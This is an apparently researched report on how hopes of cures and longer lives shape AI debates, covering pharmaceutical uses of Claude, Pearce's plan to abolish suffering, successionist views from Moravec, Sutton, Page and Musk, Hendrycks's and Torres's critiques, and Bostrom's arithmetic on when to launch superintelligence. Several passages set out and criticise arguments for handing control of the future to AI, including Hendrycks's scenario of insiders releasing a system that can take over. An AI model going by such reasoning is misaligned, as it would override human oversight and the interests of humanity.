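The early results concern office work as much as biology. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) described faster paperwork and a large drug company that relies on Claude to predict whether expensive trials will succeed. It also reported that scientists had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70 per cent while raising cell activity tenfold. Anthropic made Claude Code for software engineers, so its use on a cancer therapy is a good example of what believers in a general tool hope for. The faster paperwork also supports their case, because a specialised tool like AlphaFold can't review a trial document. But a laboratory gain is still a long way from a treatment, and by Amdahl's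 law, faster review can save no more than the time review used to take.

Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to do this anyway. It sells a research product, described in Anthropic's *Claude Science beta*, and its scientists learn where that product falls short by working with partners. Megan Cerullo's CBS News article *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* presented cures as the company's plan for continued growth after its stock-market debut in November.

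Anthropic's choice of muscular dystrophy is compatible with both charity and profit. Few children have the rare forms, but drug companies charge very high prices for rare-disease treatments, and trials can be small. Elevidys, a gene therapy for one form of muscular dystrophy, went on sale in the United States at $3.2 million per patient. Anthropic's own laboratory is somewhat better evidence of medical ambition, because the company could have sold Claude to drug firms and left the experiments to them.

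### Where most of the effort goes

Anthropic makes most of its money outside medicine. According to R&D World, its revenue reached an annual rate of about $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, mainly because of business customers and Claude Code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of the business market for AI coding at 54 per cent. It describes the product as the company's main protection against rivals, but warns that depending so heavily on one use is risky.

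Mathematics and teams of AI agents were also prominent in 2026. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). OpenAI published a proof that settles how many steps it takes to multiply very large matrices, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

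Part of the explanation is that a computer can run a program or check a formal proof in moments, so a model can practise on millions of examples and have each answer checked. Testing whether a new protein works may take weeks, and testing whether a drug works may take years. Companies that cared only about disease might therefore still train their models on code and proofs first.

They might also want AI to improve itself before they apply it to medicine. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's investor filing as a plan centred on AI that helps to build better AI. Such a plan turns Good's 1965 argument into a business strategy. R&D World reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own software. If better AI leads to cures, this work serves medicine indirectly, but it would serve almost any other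 goal equally well.

The sums are hard to compare for the same reason. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Isomorphic has raised about one per cent of that in its three rounds. These are different companies, and the same computers can run Claude for a biologist or for a bank, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the industry's effort goes into medicine. But a company can't count the whole $800 billion as medical spending merely because its leader expects cures to follow.

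DeepSeek's founder talks of curiosity rather than cures, yet his company, much like its American rivals, has trained large general models and published specialised ones for coding and mathematics. The hope of cures or longer lives therefore does not seem necessary to explain this main line of work. That hope better explains what some leaders have added: DeepMind's long commitment to proteins, Altman's $180 million and Anthropic's laboratory. It has also drawn some people to the field. Amodei came to AI from biology, and some of the researchers Sun interviewed spoke of ending disease, but nobody has counted how many would have taken the same jobs without that prospect.

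## Why do some want to end suffering by redesigning or replacing humanity?

Isomorphic Labs and Retro Biosciences are trying to treat illness and ageing without otherwise changing people much. David Pearce, a British philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998, wants to change what people and animals can feel. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he put online in 1995, he proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He predicted that it would be possible to date the world's last unpleasant experience precisely.

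### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

Most people accept Pearce's starting point, that suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it. He adds that better circumstances can't end it, because people drift back towards their usual mood after good and bad events. In a small study from 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 comparable people who had won nothing. Pearce infers that a rich and just society would still contain a lot of misery, and that ending it requires changing the brain. A much larger study of Swedish lottery winners, published in 2020, weakens this inference a little. It found that big prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, but had less effect on their day-to-day happiness.

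Pearce considers three ways to change the brain. The first is to stimulate its reward system with electrodes. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever again and again for such stimulation. Pearce does not want people to live like that, because someone in constant, uniform bliss has no reason to feed a child or do anything else. The second is drugs, which might help for a time. The third, which he prefers, is for parents to choose genes that raise their children's usual level of happiness. After many generations, people would live on what he calls "gradients of bliss". They would still feel better or worse from hour to hour, and so could still learn and choose, but their worst hours would be better than anyone's best hours now. He wants to do the same for wild animals, including prey.

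One objection is that pain is useful. Some children have a mutation that blocks pain, and they bite their tongues, walk on broken bones and often die young. Pearce answers that an alarm only has to feel different from the normal state, so a sharp drop in pleasure could replace pain. The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose condition doctors described in 2019, gives both sides some support. Rare genetic changes leave her with very little pain or anxiety, and she has worked, married and raised children. But she has burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh.

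A different objection is that some bad feelings are appropriate. Many people would not want to feel cheerful at a friend's funeral, even if it did no harm. Pearce can reply that people on his gradients would still feel less happy at a funeral than at a wedding, but a mourner might want to feel grief rather than reduced happiness.

None of this requires general intelligence in a machine. Pearce expects people to redesign their own genes, and he doubts that a digital computer could ever have a unified conscious experience.

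### From relieving pain to filling space with happy minds

Someone who disagrees with Pearce about computers can start out wanting to relieve pain and end up with a much stranger goal. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. They count the pain of a stranger, or of someone who will live in a thousand years, as much as a friend's. On the most common version, the total view, creating an extra happy person also adds to the sum. If a computer program could be happy, its happiness would count as much as anyone's.

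Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many simulated people the local group of galaxy clusters could support. He assumed that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people. The group has about 10¹³ stars, which makes 10³⁸ lives a century. His estimate for biological people alone was about a million billion times smaller. On these assumptions, digital minds would have nearly all the happiness the future could contain.

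In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Bostrom explained why such minds might also make better use of resources. They could need few resources to run, think very fast and feel pleasures more intense than any human's. If a digital mind needed a tenth of a person's resources, lived a hundred times as fast and was equally happy at each moment, the same resources would produce a thousand times as much happiness if they went to digital minds instead of people. A strict utilitarian would then give digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggested a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep the rest. This would give up almost nothing by the utilitarian's measure, and people could still be very rich, because 0.01 per cent of a galaxy is a lot.

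This conclusion rests on several premises that many people reject, including that only wellbeing matters and that the total view is correct. Critics of the total view point out that a couple who decide against a third child haven't wronged anybody. They conclude that people should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. Supporters reply that it is clearly wrong to create a child who will live in agony, so it would be odd if creating a happy one counted for nothing. The premise that computers can be conscious is purely factual, and nobody knows how to test it. If Pearce is right that they can't be, a galaxy full of digital minds would contain no happiness.

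### Machines as heirs

Successionists need not care about happiness. Moravec, who imagined the operation for moving a mind into a computer, welcomed intelligent machines as offspring. In *Mind Children* he pointed out that people already pass on far more through culture than through genes, so a machine that learned everything people know would inherit most of what makes them human. He expected people to live off the machines' work until the machines left to seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

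Comparing AIs to children is partly reasonable, since most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them. But parents don't usually die to make room for their children. They also know that their children have feelings, which nobody can yet establish about a machine. And parents who retire decide only for themselves, while replacing humanity would mean replacing everyone at once, including people who objected.

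Sutton made a more explicit argument in the September 2025 interview with Patel. He said that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can make everyone follow one plan. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced people is inevitable. This conclusion does not require humans to die out, but he has accepted that possibility elsewhere. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) reports that when he was asked about extinction on another occasion, he said it would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it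 could be.

Sutton's premise that nobody can coordinate humanity is the easiest to dispute. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely did so. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that AI companies are wrong to believe nobody can stop the race, because governments could restrict the specialised chips it depends on. Sutton could answer that a ban on superintelligence would have to last for ever, and that one defector would be enough to break it. Intelligence also leads to power less reliably than he suggests, since the cleverest people in a country don't necessarily govern it. But people do decide the fate of chimpanzees, and the gap between superintelligence and people might be more like the gap between people and chimpanzees.

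Even if all of Sutton's premises are true, they only support a forecast that succession will happen, not a reason to welcome it. Ageing has always been inevitable, and people who hope AI will abolish it do not think that makes it good. Sutton advises people to prepare for succession. If nobody could prevent it, preparing would make more sense than fighting it, but would still only be a way to cope. Believing that succession is inevitable can also help to bring it about. As Wright observes, company leaders who say that an adversary will build superintelligence if they don't are assuming that somebody must.

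Some successionists appeal to evolution instead. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the effective accelerationism movement, has said that people should follow the "will of the universe", meaning life's tendency towards greater intelligence. Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026), a post on a biologist's blog, complains that AI advocates use crude, mangled versions of evolutionary concepts. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, and bacteria do very well without any intelligence. Even if evolution did lead to cleverer creatures, that would not make them more valuable.

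The remaining idea is that greater intelligence brings greater moral worth. People don't generally believe this about each other. A surgeon with one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain would not choose between them by intelligence. Most people would save a human before a mouse, but humans also have plans, friendships and memories that a mouse probably lacks, and those may explain the preference better than intelligence does. An AI could be excellent at solving problems and have none of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of advanced technology with nobody conscious to enjoy it, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Successionists who care about minds therefore have to show that the AI replacing humanity would have a conscious mind.

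### Larry Page and Elon Musk

Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most powerful person with a reputation for welcoming AI as humanity's successor, but nearly everything known about his view comes from other people. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes an argument between the two men at one of Musk's birthday parties. Musk feared that AI could make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, and accused Musk of bias in favour of his own species. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Isaacson dates the argument to 2013, while the *New York Times* dates it to 2015.

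Writers often quote two phrases from this dispute as if Page had said them. "Sentimental nonsense" is Isaacson's own description of what Page thought of Musk's attachment to human consciousness. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page argue with Musk, summarized Page's view in *Life 3.0* (2017) as the belief that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark also wrote that Page expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark may have reported Page fairly, but Page has never set out the argument publicly at any length, so we don't know whether he would accept human extinction or simply did not expect it.

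The term "speciesist" comes from the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in the 1970s as a word for people who give a creature's suffering less weight merely because it belongs to another species. Under Singer's principle, people would have to consider the interests of a conscious AI, but the AI could not push humans aside, since eight billion humans have interests too. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable as in a person. Someone could agree that the two are equally valuable and still refuse to give up either one.

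### The "biological bootloader"

Musk has since made remarks that sound much closer to the view he attacked. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts. It prepares the machine for the main program and then stops running, though it is not necessarily deleted. Musk repeated the comparison in April 2025 without saying that he hoped it was wrong.

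In the autumn of 2026 President Trump ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "Super Intelligence". *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk announced he preferred the new term and would rename one of his companies to match. When a supporter pointed out that Musk had used the term in 2014, Musk replied on 5 October that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

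Critics read Musk's post as endorsing human replacement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several of their posts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace people with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk had claimed that humanity was building a successor species. IBTimes UK offered a milder interpretation in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader* (2026), saying that Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success while still worrying about safety. On that reading, he was making the best of something he expects anyway. He also wrote the post during banter about a name, and it does not mention what happens to people.

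His longer remarks are a better guide. In an interview earlier in 2026, which Gizmodo reported, he said it was hard to imagine humans being in charge of AI once humans had only about one per cent of the combined intelligence. He hoped to give AI values that would make it spread intelligence through the universe, and repeated his view that a curious AI would keep people around. On 20 October, two weeks after the post, he spoke to Isaacson on a podcast. According to a Chinese account by 虎嗅网, he compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which humans watch from a distance and do not try to rule. He also said that AI might still threaten human survival.

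So Musk expects people to lose control but would like them to survive. His post adds that the spread of superintelligence would be a success even so. That makes him a successionist in the sense that he accepts superintelligence taking the lead from humans, but he doesn't want humans to die out. This view is also a change from how he has described SpaceX's mission. In February, Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* quoted him as wanting to take "consciousness and life as we know it" to the stars.

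### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Musk's xAI, argued in September 2026 that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. He considers them a greater threat than accelerationists like Verdon, partly because they can talk openly about compassion without alarming anyone.

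Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind want humans to die out, and that they might be content with something like Bostrom's compromise. But he argues that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee such a compromise. A safeguard might ensure human survival but make the enormous digital future one percentage point less likely. If people would contribute only 0.01 per cent of that future's value, a strict utilitarian would conclude that the safeguard loses about a hundred times as much value as it saves. In Hendrycks's political example, the public votes to keep humans in charge of AI, but utilitarians inside the companies, who think this will deprive future AIs of too much happiness, release a system that can take over.

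The calculation is sound given its premises, but Hendrycks's evidence that people at the companies reason this way is much weaker. Much of it is about their connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. He notes that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's leading figures, who later married Amodei's sister Daniela and now works at Anthropic. That shows a close social circle, but not a shared theory of ethics. The quotations Hendrycks gives are more relevant. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one, though Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

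None of the people he names appears to have answered him directly, but some had already written on the subject. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), said in the July article *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* that making AI go well was much broader than making sure it doesn't kill everyone, which treats survival as part of the goal. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

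The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* recommended Hendrycks's article, and effective altruists replied in the comments. One called the movement almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction, and said a utilitarian might favour human control because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another pointed out that a badly designed superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anybody's happiness, so even someone who wants blissful AIs has to solve the problem of controlling AI before building it. This is a good reason for utilitarians to be careful now, but it would not deter the builders in Hendrycks's example, who believe they have already solved that problem.

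The commenters also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. His alternative, which he calls Eigenism, gives more weight to the wellbeing of those a person is more closely connected to. One commenter calculated from the Eigenism paper that a family dog would count for about three-quarters as much as all strangers from other cultures combined. Few people would accept that result, though Hendrycks says the theory matches common sense.

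He also wants the American government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. That would require officials to judge employees by their moral philosophy. Rules that forbid anyone, whatever their motive, from releasing an AI that can take control would be easier to defend.

### Torres's charge of pro-extinctionism

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they now criticise, makes a broader accusation. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for the view that digital beings should replace the human species, which they consider pervasive in Silicon Valley. The label covers people who would let an AI kill everyone, people who want AI to take over gradually, and people who hope to become digital themselves. If everyone chose to upload their minds,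 the biological species would end, so the label is literally accurate. But most readers will take "extinction" to mean mass death, and someone who wants to upload is trying to avoid dying. Torres replies that the uploaded copy would be someone else, so even voluntary uploading would be a kind of suicide.

Some people say themselves that they accept humanity's replacement. Moravec and Sutton have said so in print or in interviews, and Verdon has written that it is too restrictive to stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". Torres describes a gathering called "Worthy Successor", which the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held in a San Francisco mansion in 2025. Faggella wants a successor so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Michael Druggan, then an employee of xAI, wrote that if a worthy superintelligence took people apart for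 their atoms, they should accept it. Torres says Musk fired Druggan for this, but Druggan said only that he had left because of his posts about AI.

The accusation fits other people less well. Torres writes that Amodei promises people the option of becoming wholly digital within three to eight years. In his 2024 essay, Amodei put uploading further off, and he has since grown warier of it. Torres also accuses Yudkowsky, who campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. Torres has quoted him as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life, but in the same interview Yudkowsky said that people do not face that choice. His answer shows that he does not think humans matter more than everything else combined, but he is trying to prevent the extinction he expects.

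Scott Alexander, an influential blogger on AI, is harder to classify. In October 2026 he wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres read this as pro-extinctionism, while others read it as a preference for letting benevolent machines run things. Alexander's alternative to a ban was to give scientists time to make AI safe, which counts against Torres's reading. But he seems willing to give up human control. According to Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, he later wrote that if a superintelligence were godlike in intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit.

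Williams (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the wider movement is also too open to handing the future to AI. People could live long and happily under such an arrangement and still object that nobody had asked them. Torres thinks practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people would object, and fears that trying to impose the arrangement could start a war.

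## How are cures and longer lives used in public argument about AI?

Politicians would be much more willing to ask voters to pay for cures than for humanity's replacement. For at least 25 years, supporters of advanced technology have told governments that it will bring better health and longer lives. At first they mostly wanted research money. Now that AI companies can raise enormous sums from investors, their supporters use the promise mainly to argue against slowing the companies down.

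### The promise in Washington

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a conference on "converging technologies", meaning biotechnology, computing, brain science and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules). Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, two foundation officials, edited the proceedings. They argued that enhancing human performance should be a national priority, and thought the century could end in "world peace, universal prosperity" and greater compassion.

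Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses "Apocalyptic AI" to describe popular writing that promises immortality and a perfected world through intelligent machines. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) cites these conferences as evidence that such promises had reached the government. Bainbridge later suggested that technology would eventually offer immortality, and he helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wants to make mind uploading possible. Those views are unusual for an official who ran a research programme on intelligent systems. But Geraci's evidence is about what the two men wrote and which groups they joined, so it doesn't rule out that an official who believed in uploading still spent his budget on ordinary computer science.

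Kurzweil made the promise to Congress on 9 April 2003, when the House Committee on Science was considering a bill on nanotechnology. The bill would have authorised up to $350 million for research at the National Science Foundation, according to the summary *House Science Committee Hearing on H.R. 766* (2003). The committee had also heard alarming forecasts. Its briefing paper, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), mentions a *Wired* article by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. It also mentions *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about swarms of tiny robots that kill people.

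Kurzweil told the committee that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, and that people would then be able to keep their bodies and brains healthy "more or less indefinitely". He reminded members that life expectancy had been 37 in 1800, and said people had a "moral imperative" to continue because there was still a lot of suffering to overcome. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Kurzweil replied that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so nobody could give it up without giving up nearly all technology. He said a broad ban would push it underground, which would hold back the benefits and make the dangers worse.

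The moral argument is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's forecasts. If technology shrinks at a steady rate whatever anyone does, as his models implied, Congress could do little to make the benefits arrive sooner. If public money can speed up progress, Congress could presumably also slow down the parts that worried Joy. Kurzweil could reply that governments can influence how safely a technology arrives even if they can't stop it.

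Langdon Winner, a political theorist and another of the four witnesses, wrote on a blog that he was the only one to question the basic case for supporting nanotechnology "as compared to other national needs" (Winner, 2003). He also suggested that panels of citizens should help assess new technologies. His question applies to any promise of future cures, because the same money could pay for treatments that already work.

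Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. It is hard to give Kurzweil much of the credit, because spending was already rising before the new law passed in December 2003. President Clinton had announced a national programme in 2000, and annual federal spending rose from about $464 million in 2001 to more than $800 million in 2003. Members of Congress also had more ordinary uses in mind. At the hearing, Representative Jerry Costello gave wrinkle-free trousers and sunscreen as examples of nanotechnology.

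The law does mention Kurzweil's subject, however. It requires officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Four years after the law passed, a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. His ideas clearly influenced what officials wrote, but there is much less evidence that they affected congressional spending.

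### The deaths that delay would cause

Kurzweil used the hope that AI will save lives to ask for support. Once governments began to consider restricting AI, other people used the same hope to object that slowing AI down would kill the people it would have saved.

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have prevented it is "a form of murder". The causes of death he thought AI could fix included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He listed Kurzweil among his "patron saints", but the manifesto does not promise immortality, and Andreessen wrote that he and his allies "are not Utopians".

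He is right that delay can kill. Regulators get less blame for deaths caused by delaying a good treatment than for deaths caused by approving a bad one, because nobody can identify the people who died waiting. Economists have made this complaint about drug regulation since at least 1973, when Sam Peltzman studied American rules that required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

Even if people die because AI is delayed, it doesn't follow that the delay is murder. Murder requires intent, and most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. By Andreessen's reasoning, an investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of a cancer laboratory would also be guilty of murder.

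He also counts only the deaths that AI could prevent. A system that companies release too early might kill people, and he offers no way to compare the two totals. He lists "existential risk", the danger that humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, among the slogans of what he calls a long campaign to demoralise society. A program that brakes a car in time does not need general intelligence, so his examples support building some kinds of AI quickly but don't show that anyone should hurry towards AGI.

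### Safety or speed?

Bostrom has compared the two kinds of death and reached different conclusions depending on whom he counts. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with what sounds like a very strong case for haste. He estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses about 10²⁹ potential lives, based on how many simulated people the stars could support.

He nevertheless put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically delay technology only by years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth one per cent of that time, or ten million years.

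Nearly all the value in that calculation belongs to people who don't exist yet. Some philosophers prefer a person-affecting view, which holds that people have obligations only to those who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this view has to care about speed as well as safety, and he repeated the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book, records that this perspective "favors speed".

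Bostrom took up that side of the question in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he works out a case he had earlier described in a few paragraphs. The logic has changed very little since 2003, though the paper reads like a reversal to anyone who remembers only his main conclusion from that year.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, which may kill the patient but offers the only chance of a long life. He objects to critics who compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

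His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, roughly the worldwide life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 per cent a year, the rate for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

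Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

That figure depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would give a typical 30-year-old another 120 years, and the threshold would be 67 per cent. If superintelligence proved harmless but did nothing to slow ageing or otherwise improve life, no risk would be worth taking.

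Comparing a launch with never launching also makes the case for launching too easy, because few opponents want to wait for ever. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited length, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The practical question is how long to wait while researchers make it safer.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying over the next year. If the launch happens now, they have an 80 per cent chance of reaching the long life. If it happens next year, they first have to survive the year, so their chance is 0.99 × (1 − the new risk). Waiting is better for them if the new risk is below 1 − 0.80/0.99, or about 19.2 per cent, which means safety researchers would have to cut the risk by just over 0.8 percentage points in that year.

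Bostrom assumes a higher death rate: an average of 40 remaining years at a constant rate means that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, die each year. On that assumption, the risk still has to fall by only about two points, to just under 18 per cent. Two people could accept all of his ethics and still disagree about launching next year because one expects slightly more progress in safety research.

He turns this comparison into a formula for the best delay. It assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year:

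*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk if the launch happened today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400). If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). The formula finds the moment when another year of safety work would save no more expected life than people would lose by waiting for it. If it gives zero or a negative number, the best time is now. It gives these delays:

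| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Under the formula, if the starting risk is 50 per cent, people should wait longest when safety research is fairly slow. If it is fast, the risk soon falls enough to launch. If it hardly helps, they should launch at once and accept an even chance of dying, because waiting would not reduce the risk much and people would keep dying in the meantime. Many people would instead give up on launching if safety research failed.

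To make the model more realistic, Bostrom also tries giving each extra year of life less value than the one before, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. This favours waiting longer. Discounting, which means caring less about years that are further away, also favours waiting longer unless life after AI would be much better than life now. With a discount of 3 per cent a year, the rate he uses most, the threshold in the simple model drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent if life gets longer but no better.

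His most elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build AGI from a pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go unusually fast just after a system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In these models, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In another version, researchers test the system during the pause and launch earlier if it keeps passing.

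The plan works only if somebody can pause development at the right moment. Bostrom admits that a company that pauses alone can do so only until a rival catches up, and the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of each other. Developing AI quickly up to that point could make the lead even shorter. He is just as worried that governments might impose a pause too early, exempt their armed forces from it or never lift it. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

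### People the calculation leaves out

Someone who cares about future generations will reject the 97 per cent threshold, because it gives no weight to people who would never exist. This objection doesn't require a theory about galaxies, since plenty of people want their children to have children and would not trade that for a small chance of living to 1,400.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he added a preface saying that it left out important factors. In the comments, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor as a case for acceleration and forget the caveats. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view "all-things-considered", but that it might deserve some say in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views each get a share of the votes. That possibility is a good reason to write the paper, but it does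 not prevent the misuse that the critic feared.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the accelerationism he found in recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent". He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's models, older people have the most to gain from an early launch, but Häggström's reaction shows that people's estimates of the risk can matter more than their age.

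The surgery metaphor is also misleading about consent, because a heart patient can refuse the operation, while nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. People's interests also differ with age. A healthy 20-year-old has a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from launching from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent. An American of 80 has roughly a one in twenty chance of dying within the year, and would need the risk to fall below 15.8 per cent. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour the old, the sick and the poor, and so support an earlier launch.

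His supporters can say that a ban also imposes a loss on people who never agreed to it, since the 80-year-old loses what may be their only chance. That is true, and no policy on superintelligence could get everybody's consent. But the model treats a death caused by a launch and one that a launch might have prevented as equally bad, and many people don't.

The simple model also takes no account of who gets the extra years. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can be read as the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 56. If each extra year counts for less than the one before, as on the curve he takes from health economics, that launch is no longer better than not launching, but one that killed 90 per cent still is.

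*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier paper on the same trade-off, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks. A company leader who hopes to escape ageing could therefore favour a launch that the same calculation would rule out for someone who also counts their grandchildren.

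### Longer lives without AGI

The argument for haste is weaker if people can live longer without AGI. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for AGI, to allow that much time for safety research. The risk of death would stay at today's level for the first five years and be about a tenth of that for the other 45, so about as many people would die during the whole wait as now die in nine and a half years.

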